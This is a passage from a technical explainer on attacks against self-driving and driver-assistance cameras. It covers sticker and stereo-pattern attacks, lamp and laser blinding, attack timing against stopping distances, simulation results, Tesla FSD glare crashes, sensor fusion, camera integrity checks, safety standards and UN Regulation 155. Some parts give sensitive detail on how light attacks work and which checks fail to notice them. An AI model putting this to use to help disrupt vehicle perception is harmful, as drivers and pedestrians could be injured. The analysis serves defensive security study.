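One reason may be that these cars remember signs. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the type and position until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If it works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of success over 20 frames is

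$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

A false sign, by contrast, needs to be detected only once for the attack to succeed. If an attack caused a false detection in 10% of frames, the probability of at least one in 20 frames would be about 88%, assuming the frames were independent. Real frames are not, so these numbers only illustrate the difference.

The tests used stickers rather than camera attacks, but a car's memory of the signs it has detected should affect both. A lamp that blinds the camera for a second would not erase a stop sign already stored in memory, but a stripe that briefly makes the car misread one sign as another could leave a false reading there.

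### When a faithful camera is not enough

Guaranteeing that every image is accurate would not prevent every attack. Stickers and printed commands can mislead a car even when its camera records them accurately. Accurate images can also mislead stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions.

An object appears at different horizontal positions in the two pictures, and the difference shrinks with distance:

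$$Z = \frac{f B}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the spacing between the cameras and $d$ the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, an object 20 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. The software finds this shift by matching details between the two images.

Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels match equally well at shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 30, 20 and 15 metres. The software can therefore choose the wrong distance even when both pictures are perfect.

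A team led by Sara Rampazzi used this weakness against a vehicle by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The vehicle's software underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in neural networks.

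Ordinary objects such as a fence with regular stripes can cause the same error without an attacker. The team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong distance. For neural networks, the team changed the models themselves. Rampazzi contrasts this with "just adding more data". The article gives no success rates for the attack or the defences.

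### Which parts of the camera researchers neglect

Research on attackers and research on bad weather or poor image quality have developed largely apart. Kühr and colleagues brought them together in their survey, which adds 35 papers on robustness to the 42 on security. Robustness here has a broader meaning than adversarial robustness and includes better sensors and image processing. Their tables place the papers as follows:

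| Part of the imaging chain | Security papers | Robustness papers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 14 | 6, all of which also cover the sensor |
| Sensor, including the lens | 15 | 11 |
| ISP and other image preparation | 5 | 16, of which 15 also cover the sensor |
| Recognition and driving software | 8 | 2 |

Security researchers have concentrated on a few of the sensor's weaknesses, especially the rolling shutter. Apart from work on the colour filters mentioned earlier, the survey found no research aimed specifically at the processing steps on the sensor chip. The ISP has also received little attention, even though every image passes through one.

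Defences are more unevenly spread. Only four of the 42 security papers deal purly with defence. Three of these concern recognition software and one concerns image preparation, so none concerns the sensor or the physical world. Kühr and colleagues suggest that cars could compare camera images with maps or digital signalling equipment, but they found little work on the security benefits.

The numbers for software are low partly because the selection of papers left out well-known methods such as adversarial training and concentrated on work that considers the imaging chain. The table therefore shows where this selection has few papers, not how much research exists on each subject.

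The survey also matches each type of attack with robustness work that might help against it. Better image processing, for example, might weaken a printed pattern. But these matches rest mostly on similar operating principles, and the researchers tested only one themselves, HDR against a blinding laser. They found no close match for three specialised attacks: delaying the recognition software, using the moiré effect, and feeding false images into the camera's cable.

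## From a corrupted image to a dangerous manoeuvre

A camera attack leads to a crash only if five things are true:

1. The vehicle's camera has the weakness that the attack exploits.
2. The attacker can reach the camera, or an object in its view, for long enough.
3. The resulting error persists across frames.
4. Tracking, maps, other sensors and the driver all fail to correct the error.
5. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then acts dangerously instead of slowing down or stopping.

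If each of these has a 50% chance of being true once the previous ones are, all five are true about 3% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, and an attacker can raise some of them by choosing the car, the place and the time of day. But the chance of a crash is still lower than the 97% success rate in fooling a sign classifier.

Most research tests only part of this chain. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of automated vehicles. More than 86% of the papers dealt with perception, the software that works out what is around the car, and none studied attacks on prediction or planning. The papers generally did not test the whole driving system.

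Shen and colleagues explain that a recognition error may not affect the driving, because the missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking or a tracker may make up for the missed detection. They simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting to see how much this changes the results. The results for the recognition software often contradicted those for the whole driving system.

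That survey covered papers up to 2021, but the problem has continued since. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 papers on perception attacks published between 2019 and 2025, and only 15 of them included real-world tests.

### Which cameras are vulnerable

Attacks that blind the camera with a lamp or add stripes to its image can target the widest range of cameras, because any image sensor can saturate and rolling shutters are common in cars. Other attacks need particular hardware or settings, such as a camera without an infrared filter or one that uses temporal HDR.

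Carmakers seldom publish these details, but an attacker could learn them by testing a car of the same model, so secrecy offers little protection. It mainly makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how many cars are at risk.

### The time an attacker has

Most sensor-level attacks work only from within 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in 0.72 seconds, or about 22 frames at 30 frames per second. Whether this is long enough to cause harm depends partly on the car's stopping distance:

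$$d_{stop} = v\,t_{delay} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_{delay}$ the time the car takes to react, and $a$ its deceleration. The table uses the average delay of 296 milliseconds that Saito and colleagues measured from shutter to planner output, and assumes hard braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Time in a 10 m zone | Frames | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
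| 10 km/h | 3.6 s | 108 | 1.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.2 s | 36 | 7.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.72 s | 22 | 18 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.36 s | 11 | 63 m |

The faster a car is moving, the longer the distance it needs to stop, but the less time it spends in the attacker's range, which at high speed is only a few frames.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h hasn't yet detected a pedestrian in the road when a lamp blinds its camera for the full 10 metres. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away when the attack begins, the camera recovers at 30 metres and the car has plenty of room to stop. If the pedestrian is 25 metres away, the camera recovers at 15 metres, and the car brakes but still hits them at about 23 km/h.

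At this speed, the attack makes an avoidable collision unavoidable only if it begins when the pedestrian is between about 18 and 28 metres away. If the pedestrian is closer, the car couldn't have stopped even with a clear view, although it could have slowed down more. An attacker can choose where to attack but has little control over when someone steps into the road.

A longer range makes the timing much easier. Yan and colleagues report a coloured-stripe attack on traffic lights from more than 40 metres, which would give the attacker 2.9 seconds at the same speed. An attacker might also travel with the car instead of waiting beside the road.

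*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this kind with a screen on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim. A rear-facing camera on the attacking vehicle tracks how the victim responds. If the victim doesn't turn sharply enough, the screen changes to a picture with a stronger effect. In simulation, the attack diverted the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

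The victim's camera records the screen accurately, so this is an adversarial example and not a sensor-level attack. The physical test also used a small model car. But the study shows how an attacker could stay in range for a whole journey and correct the attack along the way. A lamp or laser on the vehicle ahead could stay in range just as long, though it would still have to cause an error in the victim's camera that served the attacker's purpose.

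### How long an error has to last

The effect of an error's duration is easier to study in simulation. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulated trips through one junction. An automated car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had right of way. Its planner looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it.

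The researchers altered the information that the perception software passed to the planner, for example by deleting one of the approaching cars. They didn't simulate a camera, so the experiment tests what happens after a recognition error, whatever caused it.

In the 8,695 trips without added errors, the odds of a collision were about 1 in 100. With added errors, they were 3.1 times as high. The odds were 2.3 times as high when errors came and went during a trip, and 3.9 times as high when errors lasted the whole trip.

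This comparison probably understates the danger of lasting errors. In the trips with intermittent errors, the program had a set probability of adding an error about every 14.5 milliseconds. In the trips meant to test lasting errors, it applied that probability only once, at the start, so at 10%, for example, nine trips in ten had no error. The probabilities ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 18%. If the trips without an error were as safe as the baseline, a lasting error that did occur made a collision roughly 16 times as likely.

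Error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.5. Delaying the information by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect either, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

These thresholds apply to one junction and one simple planner. They can't show whether a 0.72-second attack is long enough in general, because half a second matters much more just before the car enters a junction than 200 metres earlier.

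### What the car remembers

A tracker usually keeps an object's position for less than 3 seconds after the last detection. That can be longer than the 0.72 seconds in the example, so a tracker could carry a pedestrian's position through the whole attack, but only if the camera had already detected the pedestrian. The tracker also has to predict where the pedestrian is going, and the prediction will be wrong if they stop or turn during the attack. Trackers may do worse in practice, since the three that Feldman and colleagues tried with emergency lights didn't make up for the lost detections.

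Cars can keep traffic signs in memory for much longer. In their study of sticker attacks on four commercial cars, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds and then hid it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute in every trial.

This makes it hard for a short attack to hide a sign. If a camera can read a stop sign from 32 metres away, a car at 50 km/h has about 2.3 seconds to do so. An attack lasting 0.72 seconds leaves about 1.6 seconds, and one second was enough for the cars to store a sign when they were stationary.

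Wang and colleagues also recalculated the success rates of published attacks, counting an attack as successful only if the car never registered the sign. Some rates fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the network.

However, memory doesn't fully explain why most sticker attacks failed on the commercial cars. The car that forgot the sign resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only two successful attacks were on a car that remembered signs for at least a minute. Differences between the cars' recognition networks and those used to design the stickers probably mattered too.

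The tests also didn't show how the cars would drive. The researchers judged success by whether a sign appeared on the car's display, and they drove at no more than 5 mph (8 km/h). Sign recognition in many cars only informs the driver, so a missing symbol doesn't necessarily mean the car would run a stop sign.

### What maps and drivers can correct

A map can help a car correct a missed or false sign, but it may lack temporary signs at roadworks. A car that relies too heavily on the map would ignore those signs, while one that always relies on the camera gains little protection from the map.

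A map can show where a traffic light is, but not whether the light is red or a pedestrian is in the road. It is therefore a better defence against attacks on permanent signs than against attacks that blind the camera or put coloured stripes over a traffic light.

A car with driver assistance, unlike a driverless taxi, has a driver who must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver should correct many errors, but Nascimento and colleagues point to earlier findings that people often respond late and become less attentive. An attack of 0.72 seconds may also end before the driver reacts. A bright visible lamp could dazzle the driver as well as the camera, while infrared light would give the driver no sign that anything was wrong.

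### When the planner makes a dangerous choice

Nascimento and colleagues' simulation also shows that some recognition errors are much more dangerous than others:

| Error passed to the planner | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.2 times |
| The car can't see part of its surroundings | 4.9 times |
| Cars appear in the wrong direction | 2.5 times |
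| A car appears that isn't there | 2.2 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

Flare or stripes could remove a car from the information the planner receives, and a large patch of flare could hide everything in one direction. The hidden regions in the simulation were 40° to 60° wide, as wide as the whole view of a typical forward collision-warning camera.

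The position of the affected car also made a large difference. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line of traffic multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.1. Doing the same to the third car reduced the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. An attacker who can't choose which object disappears may therefore cause no harm, or even make the trip safer.

Nascimento and colleagues report that the errors also reduced the smallest distance between the cars, from an average of 8.6 metres to 7.0. This result is harder to trust, because the distance fell about as much when the probability of an error was 1% (1.62 metres) as when it was 25% (1.52 metres). Most trips at 1% with lasting errors contained no added error, so something else may have differed between these trips and the baseline. The collision results don't show the same problem, because the odds of a collision rose with the probability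 of an error.

The planner's ability to respond safely depends on whether unreliable information is flagged as unreliable. If a car vanishes from the list of detected objects, the road looks clear and there is no reason to brake. Köhler and colleagues' driving simulation shows how this can lead to collisions when a planner depends on the camera to detect people. Domeke and colleagues tested openpilot in a parked car, so their results don't show how it would respond on the road.

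Slowing down or stopping isn't always safe either, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Shen and colleagues also list attacks meant to immobilise a car, for example with a false obstacle or a traffic light that always looks red. A planner that stops whenever its camera fails would prevent some crashes but give an attacker an easy way to block a road.

### Sun glare as a natural experiment

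Low sun can blind a camera without an attacker, so crashes in glare can show how commercial cars behave when their cameras cannot see the road. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a report from CarComplaints.

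In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. The analysis covered 3,203,754 vehicles. *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart, reports that NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, including one that was fatal and two that caused injuries, and was examining six more.

FSD has a system that is meant to detect when a camera's view is impaired and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it had reviewed, this system didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

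Tesla updated the warning system after the pedestrian's death. Further analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than Tesla reported, because gaps in the company's data and labelling made it hard to identify them all.

This is stronger evidence about real driving than any laboratory attack provides, because it involves production cameras, commercial software and actual collisions. It shows that FSD could keep driving when its cameras could no longer see well enough, and that neither the car nor the driver always corrects for the loss of vision in time.

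The findings don't show how likely a crash is in glare. The nine crashes involved fog and airborne dust as well as sun, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many trips FSD completed safely in the same conditions. A fair comparison with unassisted human drivers would also require their crash rate in those conditions, since glare blinds them too.

The findings also do not show that an attacker could cause the same crashes. NHTSA describes the causes as "common roadway conditions", and sunlight is hard to reproduce with a lamp. The sun can shine into a camera for minutes, needs no aiming, and affects every car travelling in that direction. To match direct sunlight of 100,000 lux from 10 metres away, a lamp would need to produce 10 million candela, far more than ordinary headlamps.

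At night a much weaker lamp can blind a camera, and a laser can concentrate its light on the lens. The crashes therefore make the later steps of an attack more plausible, but an attacker would still have to keep the light on the camera for long enough. The warning system might also detect a sudden burst of light more easily than glare that builds gradually.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla stopped using radar for FSD in 2021 and switched off the radar in older cars with an update. Jalopnik quotes two reasons from Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. He said that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also said that people drive with eyes and a biological neural network, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the way to a general solution.

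An extra sensor can indeed make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera measures another car's sideways position with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and a radar with an error of 0.4. If the errors are independent and the software gives the camera a weight of $w$ and the radar the rest, the combined error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{w^2\sigma_{camera}^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_{radar}^2}$$

The table shows what happens when glare raises the camera's error to 2 metres:

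| Conditions | Weight on the camera | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 50% | 0.22 m |
| Clear view | 80% | 0.18 m |
| Glare, weights unchanged | 80% | 1.60 m |
| Glare, weights adjusted | 4% | 0.39 m |

If the camera and radar are weighted equally, adding radar makes the clear-weather estimate slightly worse than the camera's alone, as Musk's argument suggests, but suitable weights make it better. In glare, the radar is very useful, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable. FSD's warning system failed to detect this in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, so adding radar without improving the detection of poor visibility might have achieved less than its supporters expect.

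Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped because glare, fog and dust have little effect on it, and that automatic emergency braking might have prevented some of the crashes. This is plausible where FSD failed to detect a vehicle ahead. But the crashes alone can't show what a different system would have done, and radar gives a much less detailed picture than a camera.

Musk's comparison with human drivers shows that a car doesn't necessarily need radar or lidar to drive well, but not that current cameras are as good as eyes in difficult light. A dazzled person can lower the sun visor, move their head or slow down, whereas a fixed camera has to rely on its exposure settings and software.

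One way to improve a camera-only car is to give the network raw sensor values instead of finished images. A 12-bit raw value has 4,096 levels, compared with 256 in an 8-bit image, so the raw data may preserve a faint outline that the ISP would remove. This could help in moderate glare, but it can't help where the pixels are saturated or where the noise from flare is stronger than the outline.

The dispute therefore depends more on what happens when cameras fail than on whether they can support good driving in ordinary conditions. Without another type of sensor, a car with blinded cameras can rely only on maps and what it detected earlier until it stops or the driver takes over.

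### Whether sensor fusion stops an attack

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the car handles disagreement. Two simple rules have opposite weaknesses when an attacker affects only the camera:

| Rule | Attack hides a real pedestrian | Attack creates a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| React if either sensor reports a pedestrian | The second sensor can still reveal them | The car reacts to the false pedestrian |
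| React only if both sensors agree | The car misses the pedestrian | The car ignores the false pedestrian |

Some self-driving systems detect objects separately in each sensor's data and then compare the results, which is called late fusion. Others merge the data before detecting objects, which is called early fusion. Every system has to balance missed objects against false detections, and no rule for combining sensors helps when the second sensor can't measure what the attack changed. Radar, for instance, can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

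Of the 48 papers that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, 16 propose sensor fusion as a defence, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven papers investigate attacks on fusion systems, and several of these manipulate just one sensor. The survey attributes this partly to the difficulty of coordinating attacks on several sensors, and partly to a belief that redundancy alone provides security.

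In Bhupathiraju and colleagues' tests, an intact ordinary image was not enough to correct a corrupted thermal one. But one of their two fusion systems lost much less accuracy than the other, which suggests that better fusion methods could limit the damage.

An attacker might also make the same false object appear in both the camera and lidar data. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this with 400 stored driving scenes. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each camera image and matching points into the lidar data, placing the object 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). It detected 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians.

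The researchers didn't build the equipment to do this to a real car. An attacker would need one device to create the camera image and another to create the lidar points. The two false signals would have to appear in the same place within tens of milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. The attacker would also have to estimate how the camera and lidar line up.

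The result may be more informative about lidar than about fusion, because the detector used PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar data alone. The false lidar points may have been enough to fool it without the altered picture. The 85.5% figure also applies only when both sensors receive false data, so it doesn't show how often an intact lidar would correct an attacked camera.

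## Checking the camera: diagnostics, detectors and vehicle regulation

A carmaker can't prepare a separate defence for every lamp, laser and transmitter, so vehicles also need general checks that their cameras are working properly. Each check covers only part of the path from the lens to the driving software. Many are designed to find broken parts, but a camera may have no broken parts when an attacker uses light to interfere with its images.

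### Test patterns and checksums

Many image sensors can send a test pattern, such as a row of bars with known values, instead of an image. If the computer receives different values, there is a fault between the circuit that inserts the pattern and the computer. But the pattern doesn't come from light, so it can't show whether the lens is covered or the pixels are saturated.

A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver recalculates. A simple version adds up the pixel values and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. For pixels of 40, 80 and 50, the checksum is 170. If a cable error turns the 80 into 208, the receiver gets 42 instead, and the mismatch shows that the data has changed.

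If a lamp saturates all three pixels, each reads 255 and the checksum is 253. The receiver also calculates 253 and accepts the pixels, because the sensor calculated its checksum from values that were already false.

*MIPI CSE*, from the industry group MIPI Alliance, describes such checks for cameras that use the alliance's CSI-2 link. A cyclic redundancy check, a stronger form of checksum, finds transmission errors. A frame counter reveals lost or repeated frames, and a timeout reveals missing data. The alliance says these features can help a system meet ASIL B to D, the upper grades of a safety scale on which D is the strictest. Even at grade D, these features check only whether the data arrived as the sensor sent it.

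### Authenticated links

A checksum doesn't stop deliberate forgery, because anyone who changes the picture can calculate a new checksum to match. An authenticated link therefore uses a secret key. The sensor combines the key $k$ with the image $m$ to produce a short tag, called a message authentication code:

$$t = \text{MAC}_k(m)$$

The computer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the image if the tags differ. An attacker who feeds a false picture into the cable can't produce a valid tag without the key.

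The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes how to protect image data from CSI-2 cameras all the way from the sensor chip to the processor, whatever cables and converters lie between them. It can also confirm that the camera is genuine and encrypt the images for privacy.

Another specification protects the channel that carries commands to the camera. According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, it came out in December 2025. Without such protection, someone with access to the wiring might be able to darken the picture by changing the camera's settings, without tampering with the image data.

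However, the tag shows only that the image hasn't changed since it left the sensor. With $c'(s)$ again standing for the camera's actual image of scene $s$, the sensor sends

$$m = c'(s), \qquad t = \text{MAC}_k\big(c'(s)\big)$$

The tag on an image sent over an authenticated link is valid even if flare has hidden a pedestrian in $c'(s)$. It is also valid if the image contains infrared patches or stripes, or if radio interference altered the pixel readings before the chip turned them into numbers.

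The framework also allows weaker settings that save power and reduce heat. A carmaker can protect all, part or none of a frame and can change the setting from one frame to the next, so a car that uses the framework may not authenticate every pixel. Only alliance members can read the specifications, which makes them harder for outside researchers to examine.

### Looking for blockage and glare

Other checks examine the image itself. A program can look for areas that stay blurred or unchanged while the car is moving, which suggests dirt or tape on the lens. It can also count saturated pixels to detect glare. These methods work best when the problem covers much of the image. A road sign 94 pixels across fills only 0.4% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so stripes on the sign would hardly affect a count over the whole image.

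A nearly black picture is also hard to interpret, because a covered lens or an unlit country road can produce one. Even a widespread loss of vision can go unnoticed, as the Tesla crashes in poor visibility showed.

A program can instead learn what normal driving data look like. For *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) shone a wide laser beam at the depth camera of a small test vehicle. They trained seven programs to recognise the attack from data about the vehicle's state. The best detected 89.4% of the attack samples, but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

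In a further test with an adjusted threshold, the same program missed none of 13,902 attack samples and wrongly flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones (3.98%). The perfect detection rate needs confirmation. The researchers say each test set had nearly equal numbers of attack and normal samples, but this one had more than three times as many attack samples. A depth camera, which measures distance, may also react to a laser differently from an ordinary camera.

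### Comparing overlapping cameras

If two cameras cover the same part of the road, software can compare their images after allowing for differences in position, lens and exposure time. A pedestrian who appears in only one image could indicate a problem with one of the cameras, though another object might be blocking the second camera's view. The comparison also can't show which of the two cameras is wrong.

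Comparing pictures from two cameras is most useful when the attack reaches only one of them. Infrared light on a road sign reaches both, and if neither camera has an infrared filter, both would record the same magenta patch. If only one has a filter, the pictures will differ.

Timing can make a similar difference with a flickering lamp. Suppose the lamp alternates between 0.5 milliseconds on and 0.5 milliseconds off, and two otherwise identical rolling-shutter cameras see the sign in the same rows. If one camera starts its frame 0.5 milliseconds after the other, the bright stripes in one picture fall where the other has dark ones. If the cameras start together, the stripes match and comparing the pictures shows no difference.

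Tsai and colleagues point out that duplicate sensors help with random faults but not with an attack designed for that type of sensor. They recommend using different kinds of sensors and software. But cameras with different filters or exposure times disagree more often in normal traffic, so the software has to tolerate larger differences.

The table shows what the general checks can be expected to notice, judging by how they work:

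| Check | False picture fed into the cable | Lamp shining into one lens | Stripes or infrared light on a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pattern | No | No | No |
| Checksum, counter and timeout | Not if the attacker imitates them | No | No |
| Authenticated link | Yes, if it protects the whole frame | No | No |
| Blockage and glare detection | Only if the picture looks blocked or overexposed | Often | Rarely |
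| Overlapping cameras | Yes, in the shared area | Yes, in the shared area | Only if the cameras differ in a way that matters |

### The cost of a false alarm

At 30 checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 3.98% means more than one false alarm every second. Waiting for five alarms in a row would reduce this to about one in 93 hours of driving if the errors were independent. It would also add a delay of 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. Real errors often come in groups, for example when the sun stays low for several minutes, so false alarms would be more frequent than one in 93 hours.

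Real attacks are probably much rarer than false alarms. Suppose a fleet drives for a million hours and someone attacks a camera ten times. With one false alarm every 93 hours, the fleet would have nearly 11,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. If cars stopped at every alarm, almost all the stops would be unnecessary, and some would happen in fast traffic.

Attackers could also trigger these stops to block a road. This is easier than making a network misread a sign in a chosen way, because it doesn't require knowledge of the network or careful timing. A more sensitive detector makes the stops even easier to trigger.

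A response milder than stopping limits the harm from both false alarms and deliberate disruption. The car could slow down, ignore the affected part of the picture, rely more on other sensors, or prompt the driver to take over. It would need to stop only if it could no longer detect enough of its surroundings to continue safely.

Tsai and colleagues tested this kind of response against a different attack, in which someone alters the recognition software. Their test vehicle detected the change within 0.03 seconds, switched to a trusted copy of the software and kept driving, and it later stopped correctly at a stop sign. This method depends on having a clean copy of the software. When a lamp has blinded the camera, a second program that uses the same images does not help, so the backup has to be another camera or another type of sensor.

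### How the standards divide the problem

Industry standards deal with camera failures according to their cause. The examples below all begin with a camera image that is partly white:

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic components | A broken circuit turns part of the image white |
| ISO 21448 | Performance limits without a fault | Low sun turns part of the image white |
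| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Someone turns part of the image white with a laser |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicles | The neural network reports a clear road in the white area |
| IEEE 2020 | Automotive image quality | Engineers measure how much detail survives near a bright light |

"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. The 2020 in "IEEE 2020" is the standard's number, not its year.

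The division helps a company assign work to its engineers, but the car may not be able to determine the cause from the white patch alone. Tests designed for one standard can also miss problems covered by another. Domeke and colleagues' experiments suggest that a camera that copes with steady sunlight may still fail under pulsed light. Ordinary tests for LED flicker could reveal some weaknesses to pulsed light, but they don't necessarily include the pulses an attacker would choose.

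None of these documents is a law in itself. A carmaker has to follow them only if a regulation or a contract requires it.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) governs the cybersecurity of road vehicles. The version published in the Official Journal of the European Union includes amendments in force since 10 January 2025. *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2024) states that the regulation was binding for vehicles sold in 64 countries as of July 2024.

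Before a new type of vehicle can go on sale under the regulation, the manufacturer has to identify the vehicle's critical parts and carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment". It must protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test whether the protection works. The approval authority then tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has left out any of the threats in the regulation's annex or hasn't tested its measures sufficiently.

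This rule comes closer than the others discussed here to requiring a test with pulsed or infrared light. The annex includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could cover a laser aimed at a camera. But "short range wireless" might describe the sensors as well as the systems, which would exclude cameras, and the item appears under a heading about connectivity. Hawkes and Wietfeldt cite another item, "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor", which fits a light attack better.

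Neither item mentions light, a wavelength or a pulse rate, and the rules on testing do not set a pass mark. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An image sensor is an electronic component, but a manufacturer could argue that a lamp is not a cyber threat.

A manufacturer that accepts the threat could still choose a defence that doesn't address it. Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who chair MIPI's security working group, recommend authenticating the sensors and protecting their data. That would stop someone from replacing the camera or altering its images on the way to the computer, but not from shining a laser into the lens.

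A test with deliberate light therefore becomes compulsory only if the manufacturer identifies the attack as a risk and adds a defence against it, or if the approval authority insists. Authorities have to tell one another which methods and criteria they use, and they can comment on each other's choices. If they can't agree, a UN working party decides on a common interpretation. This process could eventually produce a shared light test without a change to the regulation.

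The regulation also covers cars already on the road. Manufacturers must monitor them for attacks, collect data that investigators can analyse, and report at least once a year. For a light attack, useful evidence would probably include camera images from just before the incident, because an ordinary log might record only that the software detected nothing.

### How one survey rates the risks

Much depends on whether the manufacturer rates a risk as high, and ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe how to calculate the rating. Kühr and colleagues devised their own method for rating the attacks in their survey, scoring impact and feasibility from 1 to 4 and combining them into a risk from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 count as high.

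Feasibility depends on knowledge, equipment, range and expertise, with more points for a more difficult attack. Köhler and colleagues' flickering laser gets 0 points for knowledge because it is a black-box attack, 4 for specialised equipment, and 1 for a range of up to 10 metres. Expertise can add at most 8 points, for a total of 13. Any total up to 13 counts as high feasibility, so the attack scores 4 for feasibility. Kühr and colleagues rate its impact as major, which scores 3.

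The formula printed in the paper is

$$R = \max\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{I \cdot F}{4 \cdot 4}\right) \cdot 5,\; 1\right)$$

where $I$ is impact and $F$ feasibility. This can't be what they used. The fraction is never more than 1, so it rounds to either 0 or 1, and the final risk can only be 1 or 5. The laser attack would get 5. All sixteen values in the paper's own risk table fit a formula that multiplies by five before rounding:

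$$R = \max\left(\text{round}\left(5 \cdot \frac{I \cdot F}{4 \cdot 4}\right),\; 1\right)$$

For the laser attack, this gives 5 × 12/16 = 3.75, which rounds to 4, the rating in the survey.

Of the fifteen attacks in the sensor layer, six have a high risk:

| Attack | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared light aimed at the camera (Wang and colleagues) | Severe | 5 |
| Flickering laser aimed at the lens (Köhler and colleagues) | Major | 4 |
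| Flickering LEDs lighting an object (Sayles and colleagues) | Severe | 4 |
| Coloured stripe over a traffic light (Yan and colleagues) | Severe | 4 |
| Flickering LED light against lane detection | Major | 4 |
| Moiré patterns | Major | 4 |

Petit and colleagues' blinding attack also gets 4, but the survey places it in the physical-world layer. The attack that feeds false images into the camera's cable gets only 1, because it is so difficult to carry out. MIPI's framework is best suited to stopping this attack, but all six attacks in the table take effect before the link begins. The framework still has other uses, such as detecting unauthorised replacement cameras.

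The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Sayles and colleagues' attack has a "severe" impact, meaning life-threatening or fatal injuries, although they tested it on photographs of objects such as a coffee mug. Köhler and colleagues' attack is rated only "major", even though it caused many more collisions in a driving simulator. One reason is that Kühr and colleagues added their own criterion, which gives a higher impact to attacks that produce a result the attacker chose. If the impact of Sayles and colleagues' attack were "major", its risk would fall from 4 to 3, which is no longer high.

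Rating feasibility also involves choices. Kühr and colleagues left out the time needed to develop an attack, which the standard includes. They measured the attacker's "window of opportunity" by the distance used in the original experiment, so a laser attack gets the same score whether the car is parked or passing at 50 km/h.

The ratings apply to attacks in general, not to a particular car. The infrared attack has the highest possible risk rating, but it should fail against a camera with a suitable infrared filter. A manufacturer assessing its own vehicle could therefore reasonably reach a very different rating, and under Regulation 155 the manufacturer's rating influences what the approval authority tests.

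### The new rules on automated driving

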